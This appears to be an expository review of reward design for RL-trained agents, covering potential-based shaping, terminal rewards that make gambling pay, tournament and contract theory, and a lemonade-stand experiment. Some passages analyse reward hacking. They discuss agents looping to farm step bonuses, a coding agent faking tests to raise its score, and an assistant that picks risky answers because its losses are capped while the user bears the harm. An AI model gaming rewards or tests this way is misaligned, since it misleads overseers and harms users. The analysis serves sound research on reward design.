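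Step rewards can change the best strategy even when each one seems sensible, because the best strategy depends on the total reward over the rest of the attempt. Suppose a coding agent has a repair ready at step 20 that would pass the tests 80% of the time. It can submit the repair, or spend the remaining thirty steps on further checks and small edits that lower the chance to 70%. If a reviewer gives 0.02 for every purposeful step and passing gives 1, submitting averages 0.8 and carrying on averages 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Each grade may be fair by itself, but together they reward the agent for working past the point where it should stop. To prevent this, the reward per step would have to be below about 0.0033.

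Wu and colleagues single out step rewards that depend only on the latest result. Such a reward might credit an agent for looking up a fact it had already found ten steps earlier. To test different rewards, they built a task in which an agent pays to use unreliable tools and then guesses a hidden answer. They could calculate the best policy for this task exactly. Models trained on different rewards made different decisions. When the researchers brought the step rewards closer to the choices that were best for the final outcome, the models' decisions moved closer to those choices too.

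### Fifty steps and a single reward

Step rewards based on a potential $\Phi$ can leave the best policy unchanged and still change how fast an agent finds it. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, for learners that keep a table of estimated returns and correct it after each step. A learner that starts with zeros in its table and receives potential-based rewards makes the same corrections as one that starts with $\Phi$ in its table and receives no step rewards, so the step rewards act as initial estimates. Bahrpeyma adds that the two learners behave identically only if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, and that the result doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

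Good first guesses matter because an agent that earns nothing until the end may never see a reward. Suppose a task has fifty steps, each with one right action, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that is right with probability $p$ at each step succeeds with probability $p^{50}$. Now suppose the task also gives a reward after every ten correct steps, and that once the agent has earned the reward for a ten-step stretch, it repeats that stretch without mistakes. The table compares the two cases.

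| Chance of the right action at each step | Average attempts needed, reward only at the end | Average attempts needed, reward every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 quadrillion | at most 5,120 |
| 80% | 70,000 | at most 47 |
| 90% | 194 | at most 14 |

If a task takes 50 correct actions in a row and is rewarded only at the end, an agent choosing at random between two actions at each step would need about 36 years on average to succeed once, even at a million attempts per second. Each additional step doubles that time. With a reward after every ten correct actions, the agent can learn ten at a time, so the attempts needed for each group of ten are added together instead of multiplied.

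Language models usually start out far better than chance, and most real tasks offer several good routes and opportunities to correct mistakes. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete all fifty steps in 61% of its attempts and could learn from the final reward alone. At 90%, it would complete them in only about 0.5% of attempts, and about 95% of groups of ten attempts would contain no success. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

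### What intermediate rewards save in computation

In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) measured a different benefit, using value iteration, a method that calculates the value of every state from a complete description of the task. All values start at zero. In each round, the method updates every state from the rewards and values of the states one step away, so the effect of a reward spreads back one step per round. If the only reward is at the goal, a starting state *n* steps away first gets a positive value in round *n*.

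If every route passes through the same checkpoints in the same order, and the agent can collect each checkpoint's reward only once, value iteration needs as many rounds as there are steps in the longest gap between rewards. In one of the paper's grids, this reduces the number of rounds from 8 to 3. In a fifty-step task with a checkpoint every ten steps, it would fall from 50 to 10. The saving is much smaller than for an agent that has to find a successful attempt by chance, because value iteration starts with a model of the environment and doesn't need to explore.

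In this single-route case, the agent still takes the shortest path, but it may not when different routes have different checkpoints. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a small maze with three routes to the goal, where picking up a key or opening a door earned 2 points. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent settled on the shortest route, about 12 steps long, when the goal was worth 1,000 points, but took a 24-step route with more keys and doors when the goal was worth 10.

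Discounting explains the difference. A goal worth 10 contributes 3.1 to the return if the agent reaches it on step 12 and 0.9 on step 24. The extra keys and doors can make up for that loss of about 2.3. With a goal worth 1,000, the loss is about 225, far more than they can make up for. More training did not remove the detour. The average route to the 10-point goal grew slightly between 350 and 3,150 practice attempts, from 22.7 steps to 24. The agent with the 1,000-point goal also took long routes at first, averaging 22.5 steps after 150 attempts, but later found the short one. In that case, the rewards for keys and doors helped early learning but did not determine the final strategy.

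In a version of the game Pacman, one step reward mostly sped up learning, while another changed the agent's strategy. The agent earned 10 points for winning and lost 10 for being caught. With no other rewards, it won 0.6% of games after 1,000 practice games and 96% after 2,500. With 1 point for each piece of food, it won 78% after 1,000 and 98.4% after 2,500. Eating all the food is how Pacman wins, so the food reward mostly helped the agent reach the same success sooner. When the agent also earned 1 point for every step it survived, it won only 12.9% after 2,500 games, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost. Winning also stopped it from earning more survival points.

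Pacman can eat each food pellet only once, but an agent can collect survival points repeatedly. In another example by Zhai and colleagues, a repeatable checkpoint is worth 100, the goal is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying at the checkpoint forever is worth about 1,000, so the agent won't go to the goal however much computation it uses. They recommend keeping repeatable rewards small, and cite the rewards used to train agents for the video game Dota 2. Winning earned 5 and destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, but gaining gold earned only 0.006.

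### Learning step values from final results

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under one assumption, grading only the final result doesn't require far more data than rewarding each step. They start from a fixed collection of attempts, each with a total reward but no rewards for single steps. They then estimate the step rewards by finding the ones that add up to the totals with the least squared error. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list the items but print only the total, which is possible with enough varied receipts. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the data.

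Their bound on the error is

$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true average return of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is its average return according to the estimated step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of attempts in the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. With everything else fixed, a task five times as long needs 125 times as many attempts to keep the same bound. This growth is polynomial in the number of steps, whereas the search for a lucky attempt grows exponentially.

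The assumption concerns $C(\pi)$, which measures how well the data cover the policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, between how often the policy would produce a pair and how often the data contain it. The bound is useful only if $C(\pi)$ is moderate.

Consider fifty independent yes-or-no choices, each of which adds something to the total. If the data come from random choices, each answer to each choice appears in about half of the attempts, so $C$ is 2. The best complete list of fifty answers would appear only about once in $2^{50}$ attempts. The main advance in the proof is to show that the data need to cover only the single steps, whereas researchers had feared that they must contain the complete list.

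In the fifty-step task where one mistake ruins the attempt, $C$ is $2^{50}$ for random data, because hardly any attempt gets as far as the last correct step. The bound then has no practical value, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the savings from intermediate rewards. Jia and colleagues count how many attempts a learner needs once its data include the relevant steps. The search calculation measures how long an agent takes to reach those steps, and Zhai and colleagues count rounds of computation on a known map. Grading the steps in a fixed collection of failed attempts wouldn't add the steps that are missing from it, but giving step rewards during training can lead the agent to places it would otherwise never reach.

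The theorem also assumes that the final grade is the sum of the true step rewards, so step grades and final grades measure the same thing in different detail. If the final grade doesn't reflect whether a coding agent deleted someone's files, no number of final grades will show how much that step should have been penalized.

A popular way to create step rewards without human graders is to estimate from further attempts how likely success is after each step. Jia and colleagues also studied this method and proved that it is safe to reward an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than a reference policy's average action in the same state. Rewarding the estimated chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy.

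Suppose a quick patch raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 immediately and keeps it there for all ten steps, while a patient approach leaves it at 0.3 for nine steps and then raises it to 0.8. If each step's reward is the current chance of success, the quick patch earns 5 in total and the patient approach earns 3.5, so the worse strategy earns more. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, the totals are 0.2 and 0.5, which ranks the strategies correctly. The reference policy's advantage is the task's own reward plus the average change in that policy's value, so it is a potential-based reward with that value as its potential.

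Step grades are worth paying for if they reduce the number of attempts needed by a larger factor than they raise the cost of each attempt. If running an attempt costs $0.50 and grading a step costs $0.10, grading all fifty steps makes each attempt eleven times as expensive, while grading five milestones only doubles the cost. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, grading milestones reduces the number of attempts from 194 to about 14, so it is well worth the money. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, it would be hard to justify for learning speed alone.

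### A bonus for stepping into lava

A reward can satisfy the shaping theorem and still teach an agent the wrong thing for a while. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, minus a deduction for time. Stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. The agents had no memory and saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five area around themselves.

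One of the step rewards used a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. As Grześ's rule requires, the potential was zero wherever an attempt ended, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, the potential was −0.5, so a step into the lava raised it to 0 and earned a bonus of 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best possible step toward the goal.

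The theorem still holds. The discounted step rewards add up to 1 whether or not the agent dies, because dying gives it in one step what it would otherwise have collected over the rest of the route. Only an agent that reaches the goal also gets the task's own reward, so stepping into the lava is never the best choice. But the widely used PPO algorithm, which trains the agent, adjusts the policy using single rewards, short sums of rewards and a critic, which is a network that estimates future returns. It does not compare complete strategies. If the critic had already learned how the potential changes the value of each state, the bonus would cancel out and the updates would be the same as without shaping, but at the start of training it has not learned this.

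Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore predicted that shaping would cause more deaths early in training. They compared the straight-line potential with one based on the shortest walkable path, and with a bonus for getting closer that had no matching penalty for moving away. Each version had ten training runs of 3 million steps. These are the results with the larger view:

| Step reward | Attempts ending in lava, first 500,000 steps | Success after training | Runs that never learned |
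|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 76% | 1 of 10 |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 61% | 3 of 10 |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 93% | 0 of 10 |
| Bonus for getting closer only | 7.7% | 0% | 10 of 10 |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths without clearly speeding up learning. The shortest-path potential also gives a bonus for stepping into lava, but it leads agents through the gap, and they learned faster with it than with no step reward. This advantage was clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007) than with the larger one, where it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Agents without step rewards soon learned to avoid the lava. After that, when they failed, it was usually because they ran out of time, and in 88% of those cases they had never crossed the line. They needed help finding the gap, which a straight-line distance does not provide.

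The bonus for getting closer caused the same problem as in the bicycle example. An agent can step back and forth between two squares and earn about 2 in discounted bonuses, more than it could get for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, including the 10 on a grid with a wall in place of the lava. The bonus also had the lowest death rate in the table, because an agent moving back and forth rarely steps into lava.

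Even a sensible potential could make learning worse. On the grid with a wall and the smaller view, all ten runs without step rewards learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did. Those three agents went in loops until time ran out. Their failed attempts collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones, about 2.6 against 2.1. One possible cause is that a negative potential with $\gamma$ below 1 gives a small positive reward even for standing still. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays at the starting distance earns 0.01 per step.

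Adding 1 to every potential except those at the end of an attempt turns that small reward into a small penalty. In theory, this barely changes the ranking of policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried it on the grid with the wall, and two of ten runs still never learned, so the small reward can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that the critic can't learn the shaped values from such a small view, or that the way their program rescales rewards interferes, but they tested neither idea.

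They did not try the same change on the lava grid. The change would turn the 0.5 bonus for stepping into the lava halfway along into a 0.5 penalty, which might prevent some of the early deaths. It would also reduce the reward for the final step into the goal by nearly 1.

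## Theory: why paying for the final result can make gambling pay

A single reward at the end of a task does not by itself make an agent gamble. If the reward is proportional to the result $X$, the average reward depends only on the average result:

$$\mathbb{E}[a+bX]=a+b\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

The spread of results affects the average reward only when a graph of reward against result is not a straight line, as with a pass mark, a prize for coming first or a limit on losses.

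On a graph of reward against result, a bend in the curve makes gambling worthwhile wherever a straight line between two points on the curve lies above it. The line gives the average reward from a gamble between those two results, so where it is higher, the gamble earns more on average than a guaranteed result equal to the gamble's average. The earlier all-or-nothing reward for passing ten tests favoured a risky rewrite over a repair that was certain to pass five because the line from zero tests to ten has a height of 0.5 at five tests, where the curve is still at 0. An agent that is sure of passing ten tests has no reason to gamble, because no line passes above the curve there.

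### Needing 100 and holding 50

In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist explains the classic analysis of a pass mark, from a 1965 book by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. A gambler starts with 50 and needs 100. On each bet she can stake any part of what she has, and she doubles the stake with probability $p$ or loses it. She plays until she has 100 or nothing. In bold play, she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. In timid play, she stakes 1 each time.

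For timid play from a fortune of $x$ with a target of $a$, the chance of success is

$$f(x,a)=\frac{(q/p)^x-1}{(q/p)^a-1}, \qquad q=1-p$$

when $p$ is not one half, and $x/a$ when it is. Larger fixed stakes use the same formula with a larger unit of money.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 100 if $p=0.45$ | Chance of reaching 100 if $p=0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
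| 10 | 26.8% | 73.2% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 50 (bold play) | 45% | 55% |

The averages explain these numbers. Each bet changes the gambler's average fortune by $2p-1$ times the stake. She ends with either 100 or 0, so her average final fortune is 100 times her chance of success. If $S$ is the average total of all her stakes, then

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{50+(2p-1)S}{100}$$

At $p=0.45$, every unit she stakes costs her 0.1 on average. Bold play stakes 50 once and loses 5 on average, which leaves a 45% chance of success. Timid play lasts about 500 bets and loses almost the whole 50 on average. At $p=0.55$, every unit she stakes gains 0.1 on average, so she wants to make small bets, which let her stake more in total before the game ends. If the casino has no minimum stake, she can bring her chance of success as close to 100% as she likes.

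No strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler. Siegrist proves this by showing that changing a single bet and then returning to bold play never raises the chance of success, and that this is enough to rule out any better strategy. Some other strategies do equally well. A gambler with 60 has the same chance of success if she stakes 10 instead of 40, tries to reach 100 without dropping to 50, and stakes everything if she does drop to 50. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that when stakes are capped, staking as much as the rules allow is not necessarily best for some limits.

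She bets only because the pass mark is 100 and stopping at 50 earns her nothing. If she could keep whatever she had, her best choice at $p=0.45$ would be not to bet, because she already has 50 and bold play would leave her with 45 on average.

A coding agent that has to pass every test is in a similar position. If each small edit is more likely to help than to do damage, many small edits give it the best chance. But if its edits do more damage than good on average, it may have a better chance with one sweeping rewrite. The same reward can therefore favour either patience or gambling, depending on how good the agent is at the task.

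### Behind and ahead

A gambler at 50 is exactly halfway. To see what happens to an agent that is behind or ahead, assume that its final score follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that it needs to reach $T$. Its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If the agent expects to finish below the mark, $\mu-T$ is negative, and a larger $\sigma$ brings the fraction closer to zero and raises the chance of passing. If it expects to finish above the mark, a larger $\sigma$ lowers the chance.

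An agent rewarded only for reaching a pass mark should take more risk when it expects to fall short and less when it expects to pass. If it expects to miss the mark by 10 points, it passes 2.3% of the time when its score has a standard deviation of 5, and 31% of the time when the standard deviation is 20. If it expects to beat the mark by 10 points, it passes 98% of the time with the smaller standard deviation and 69% with the larger.

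The formula also shows how much average score an agent will give up for a wider spread. The agent that is 10 points short with a standard deviation of 5 would switch to a method with a standard deviation of 20 even if that lowered its average by 29 points. It would then be 39 points short, but its chance of passing would rise slightly because 39 divided by 20 is less than 10 divided by 5.

An agent following a single policy can switch between caution and recklessness within one attempt, depending on how many points it still needs to pass. Suppose it has two moves left. A safe move adds 1 point for certain, and a risky move adds 3 points with probability 0.3, or 0.9 on average. If the agent is 2 points short, it makes two safe moves and always passes. If it is 3 points short, two safe moves aren't enough, so it takes the risky move, and takes it again if the first one fails. It then passes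 51% of the time.

Economists have found the same pattern in contests. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) describes a 1986 analysis by Bronars of contests in which players move in sequence. Bronars found that the trailing player tends to take more risk to catch up, while the leader protects the lead. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) extends this to players who are weak because of low ability, a handicap or a poor earlier round. Weak players should maximise the variability of their results and strong players should minimise it, though players in between should sometimes take a moderate amount of risk.

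### A prize for coming first

A tournament works like a pass mark that depends on the rivals' scores. For example, ten contestants might each choose between a safe action that scores 5 and a gamble that scores 20 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If each point earns the same reward, the safe action is better because it averages 5 points and the gamble averages 4. But the gamble can be better if there is a single prize for the top score, with ties broken by lot. If nine contestants play safe, the tenth wins with probability 0.1 by also playing safe and 0.2 by gambling.

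The other contestants have the same incentive to gamble, so they won't all stay safe. Gambling remains the better choice for each contestant until nine of the ten are doing it. The tenth then does better playing safe, because a score of 5 wins whenever all nine gambles fail, which happens 13.4% of the time. The group's average score drops from 5 to 4.1, and each gambler's chance of winning is 9.6%, slightly lower than the 10% when everyone played safe.

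If everyone except the lowest scorer gets a prize, the incentive reverses. When nine contestants play safe, the tenth gets a prize with probability 0.9 by playing safe and only 0.2 by gambling.

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, give the general rule that more variable results help a contestant when fewer than half win and hurt when more than half win. As with a pass mark, the effect depends on whether a typical contestant is below the cutoff, as when only the top tenth win, or above it, as when nine tenths win. In a large contest with bell-curve scores where 10% win, a contestant who doubles the standard deviation of their own scores while everyone else's stays the same raises their chance of winning from 10% to 26%. If 90% win, the same change lowers their chance from 90% to 74%.

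By the same rule, a contestant does better by copying its rivals when there are many winners and by doing something different when there are few, because a contestant whose results rise and fall with everyone else's rarely finishes at the top. Gaba and colleagues found that in their model these choices are best whatever the rivals do. The same is true in the example with ten contestants, except for the last safe player, because the example's scores don't follow a bell curve.

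### Contestants who also choose how hard to work

The economic theory of tournaments started with contestants who had no choice over risk. In Lazear and Rosen (1981), *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, two workers each produce an output equal to their investment in skill, $\mu$, plus luck. The higher output earns a prize $W_1$ and the lower one $W_2$. Each worker invests until the cost of a little more skill equals the extra chance of winning times the gap between the prizes:

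$$C'(\mu)=(W_1-W_2)\,g(0)$$

Here $C'$ is the cost of one more unit of skill, and $g(0)$ is the probability density of a tie in luck. When this density is high, luck often leaves the two nearly level, so a small improvement is likely to decide the winner. Investment depends on the gap between the prizes, not on their overall level.

Lazear and Rosen proved that a tournament with the right gap between the winner's and loser's prizes leads risk-neutral workers to invest exactly as much as they would if they were paid the full value of what they produced. A bonus for beating a fixed standard can have the same effect. Employers might choose a tournament because it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced.

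According to a footnote in the paper, the workers can't choose the spread of their output, and this doesn't affect the result for risk-neutral workers. But Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, gave contestants that choice and found that in the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and put in little effort.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto explain the mechanism with a version in which both players choose their risk, see each other's choice and then decide how hard to work. Two equally able players work equally hard, so each wins half the time whatever the risk. More risk makes the result depend more on luck and less on effort, so both can work less without hurting their chances.

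Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, luck follows a bell curve, and effort $a$ reduces a contestant's payoff by $a^2/2$.

| Standard deviation of luck | Effort of each player | Average payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for both | 2.8 | 46.0 |
| 10 for one, 20 for the other | 1.8 | 48.4 |
| 20 for both | 1.4 | 49.0 |

Each player gains by moving to the higher risk, whatever the other has chosen. The employer then gets half the effort for the same prize. Doubling the prize gap would restore the effort, but the players would double the risk again if they could. Lazear and Rosen's theorem therefore needs some outside limit on risk.

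As a remedy, Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the player with the "most moderate" output instead of the highest. An extreme result then loses, so players can sustain low risk and high effort. Hvide suggests this could help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) examines how the number of prizes affects contests in which players choose effort but not risk. If luck rarely produces extreme results, the top scores are close together and a little more effort can decide first place, so a single prize produces the most effort. If extreme luck is common, as with sales of creative work, the winner is often far ahead and extra effort seldom changes who wins. In the most extreme cases, the best scheme rewards everyone except the player in last place.

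By the one-half rule, that scheme would also discourage gambling. But Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, found that when players choose their own distribution of luck, a single prize maximizes average effort for a wide range of effort costs. This result is consistent with Hvide because Kim and colleagues compare ways of dividing a fixed prize budget. A single prize can produce more effort than several smaller ones but less than a scheme without ranks.

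Players who overrate themselves may take less risk and work harder than players who judge their ability correctly. In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's model, a player who wrongly expects a large lead chooses low risk to protect it. If the expected lead is 20 points, the player expects to win 92% of the time when both players' scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 76% when both have a standard deviation of 20. Lower risk also increases the effect of effort on the chance of winning, so the player may work harder. If the overconfidence is very large, the player reduces effort instead.

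The result on effort applies to AI agents only when steps carry a penalty, because an agent doesn't dislike work and otherwise gains nothing by doing less. The result on risk applies even without a penalty.

GRPO also compares attempts with one another, but its effect is nearly the opposite of a single prize. In a group where nine attempts play safe and score 5 and the tenth gambles, the gamble's advantage is +3 if it succeeds and −3 if it fails. The size of the win makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A gamble that succeeds 20% of the time therefore has an average advantage of −1.8, even if a win scores 100 and a failure scores 0, so that gambling averages 20, four times the safe score. While gambles are rare, few groups contain more than one, so training would mostly push the agent away from the better action. Gambling is still the best policy under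 these rewards, but training with GRPO may not find it.

### A floor under losses

Gambling also becomes attractive when the agent doesn't bear the full loss. Economists call this limited liability, after company owners who can lose no more than they invested. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the task ends. The agent can never lose more than it has left, so with a budget of $b$, an outcome with reward $R$ counts as

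$$\tilde R=\max(-b,\,R)$$

One example is an AI assistant talking with a person who has limited patience. The person can end up satisfied (a reward of 10), neutral (1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). The budget is the satisfaction built up so far, and the person leaves when it runs out. The assistant can ask vaguely for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, very detailed one.

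| Action | Possible outcomes | Average reward | Average if losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral, 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | Satisfied, 90%; dissatisfied, 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | Satisfied, 95%; very dissatisfied, 5% | 4.5 | 9 |

With plenty of budget, the moderate answer is best for the agent. With a budget of 10 and one round left, a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both count as a loss of 10 for the agent, so the extreme answer is best. It stays best for any budget below 50. The person still bears the whole loss and would do 2.5 points better on average with the moderate answer.

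The assistant is still risk-neutral. A reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for anything else has a similar lower limit, so a coding agent that deletes a database earns the same 0 as one that fails a single test. For the same reason, a language model that gets points only for correct answers loses nothing by guessing.

The floor can also make an agent more cautious, because an agent that runs out of budget loses all its future rewards. Its value for an action is the clipped reward now plus the average value of the rounds it survives to play. Clipping favours the gamble, and the wish to survive favours safety. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove which effect wins under different conditions:

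- With a small budget and little time left, the agent chooses the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is.
- With a small budget and a long time left, it chooses the action most likely to keep it going, even if that action earns less.
- With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward. The budget this requires gets smaller as the end approaches.

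A rough calculation shows how long "a long time" is for the assistant. From a budget of 10, it would have to ask for more detail 11 times before it could survive one dissatisfied response to a moderate answer. An extreme answer would get it nearly there in one round but end the conversation 5% of the time. Later rounds are worth about 7 points each, so slow progress loses roughly 64 points. With $T$ rounds left, the 5% risk reduces the expected total by about $0.35T$, so caution is better only if more than about 180 rounds remain. This fits the calculation by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

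A larger penalty does not solve the problem. If the reward for a very dissatisfied person were −1,000 instead of −100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still count it as −10. The designer can reward a different outcome instead, but only one that the dangerous action cannot produce. A bonus for satisfaction would favour the extreme answer, but a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral response would make the assistant ask for more detail in the last round, which is safe but not very helpful.

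The penalties for crashes and unsafe states described earlier worked because the agent received them in full. The designers of a training run can often do the same here by recording the whole loss at the last step, even though the task is over. This isn't possible when the harm appears only after the attempt has ended and nobody connects it with the agent. The model is also simple in that it has a single resource and the agent knows the probability of every outcome.

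### Paying in a straight line

If bends in the reward cause the gambling, the obvious remedy is to make the reward linear. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found that linear pay is optimal for an agent that works over a long period and can adjust along the way. They attribute this partly to the agent's many options, which let it exploit a complicated pay rule. For example, if pay depends on reaching a pass mark, an agent that has already reached it can stop working, and one far below it can gamble. With linear pay, the next point is worth the same to both agents.

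Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, deal with gambling directly. Their agent chooses how hard to work, privately sees the result $x$, and can then add any gamble that leaves the average unchanged, at no cost. If $v$ is the agent's reward for each final result, the best gamble gives it an average of

$$v^c(x)=\sup\{(1-p)\,v(w)+p\,v(z)\;:\;(1-p)w+pz=x\}$$

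The highest average reward an agent can reach from $x$ is the highest point above $x$ on the reward curve or on any line between two of its points. With a pass mark of ten tests, an agent that has passed $x$ tests can reach an average reward of $x/10$ by gambling. A designer who sets this pass mark therefore gives the same average reward as one who gives a tenth of a point per test, but gets only results of ten or zero.

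To prevent this, the reward must never bend upward, a condition Barron and colleagues call the no-gaming constraint. They prove that a straight-line reward is best when the agent is risk-neutral and its pay cannot fall below some minimum. A reward that rises more slowly at higher results also satisfies the constraint, but for the same money it gives the agent less incentive to work.

Straight-line pay costs the employer more than would be necessary if the agent couldn't gamble. Without gambling, the cheapest way to motivate an agent that can't pay fines is to concentrate the reward on very high results, which are the best evidence of hard work. With straight-line pay, the employer also has to pay for mediocre results, and the pay has to start from the worst result the agent could gamble on. If the agent gets half of every unit above the worst possible result and produces 10 on average, it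 earns an average of 5 when the worst result is 0 and 50 when the worst result is −90. As the worst possible result gets worse, the employer settles for less effort.

Paying people by output has a further cost, because most of them dislike risk. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), explains that such pay exposes employees to luck and that the employer ultimately bears the cost. The best pay rule for a risk-averse agent may therefore level off at high results. If gambling is costly for the agent, Barron and colleagues find that the best rule can bend upward a little, and that it approaches a straight line as that cost falls. They also show that shifting results in time works like a gamble. For example, a salesperson with a bonus for a very good month can bunch sales into one month, and linear pay removes the reason to do so.

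Most of these costs disappear for an AI agent. Rewards in training are only numbers, so a generous scheme costs nothing extra, and standard training methods give the agent no dislike of risk. Linear pay still has an advantage when the designer doesn't know everything the agent can do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, gives the example of an agent who receives a third of the output and has a known method that would earn it 400 on average. The agent would only choose an unknown method that earned it at least as much, so the employer, who keeps twice the agent's share, gets at least 800 on average. Carroll proves that no other fixed contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that an employer can usually do better by choosing at random among several linear contracts,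 if the employer trusts randomness to protect against the worst case.

The guarantee holds only if the measured output is what the employer values. Holmström cites the bank Wells Fargo, where strong incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. The guarantee would fail in the same way if an AI agent edited the tests to raise its score, and a linear reward would rise with every test it faked.

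The reward should be linear in the value of the result, which may depend on reaching a pass mark. If a program that passes half its tests is useless, for example, a reward for the share of tests passed overvalues it, and an agent that gambles on passing all of them is doing what the designer wants. An all-or-nothing reward is unsuitable when partial results have some value, or when some failures do more harm than others.

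Rewards along the way can bring the total reward under a pass mark closer to being proportional to the score. Suppose the pass mark is 20 and the agent again chooses between the safe action that scores 5 and the gamble that scores 20 with probability 0.2. With a weight of $\lambda$ on progress, the agent receives $1-\lambda$ for passing and $\lambda/20$ per point. The safe action earns $0.25\lambda$ and the gamble earns 0.2 on average whatever $\lambda$ is, so the agent plays safe only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. A small weight on progress would not change the choice. Potential-based step rewards with a potential of zero at the end would not change it either, however large they are, because they preserve the best policy even when it is a gamble.

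## Experiments and records: people paid by result, by rank or by period

The theory so far describes an agent that maximizes its average reward. Experiments on people can test this theory, but people also dislike risk and effort, so some of the results depend on traits that a trained agent may not have.

### A lemonade stand with three pay schemes

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports experiments in which 379 people ran a computerized lemonade stand under different pay schemes. In each of the game's 20 periods, the player chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use, then saw the profit and one hint from customers, such as that the lemonade was too sweet.

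Every player started with a letter from the previous manager, who had done well selling sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district and had never tried another location. The best strategy was to sell sweet, cheap pink lemonade at the school. Small changes to the old recipe brought small gains. Players who moved to the school matched the old profits only if they also made large changes to at least two other choices, so exploring was likely to lower profits before raising them.

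One group earned a fixed 50 francs per period (100 francs were worth a dollar). Another earned half the profits from all 20 periods. The third earned nothing for the first ten periods and half the profits from periods 11 to 20. This scheme is the exploration contract from Manso's earlier theoretical work on paying for innovation.

| Pay | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Players at the school in period 20 | Average profit per period |
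|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 francs |
| Half of profits from period 11 | 82% | 80% | 111 francs |

The exploration contract is a mixture of the other two schemes, yet it produced better results than either. Players with a share of all profits lost money whenever an experiment failed, so they mostly adjusted the old recipe. Players on the exploration contract could fail for ten periods without losing pay and then profit from what they had learned. Their exploring was not expensive for the business either, since average profits were similar in all three groups during the first ten periods and diverged afterwards.

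The evidence that profit sharing is worse than a fixed wage is weaker. Of the players on profit sharing, 40% ended at the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.09).

The exploration contract gives no weight to profit in the first ten periods and full weight to profit in each of the last ten, so a player who found the school in period 12 earned from it nine times. A single terminal reward, based only on the last period's profit, would not penalize failure in the first nineteen periods, but it would also give a player no reason to use a good location before the end. Ederer and Manso did not test that scheme.

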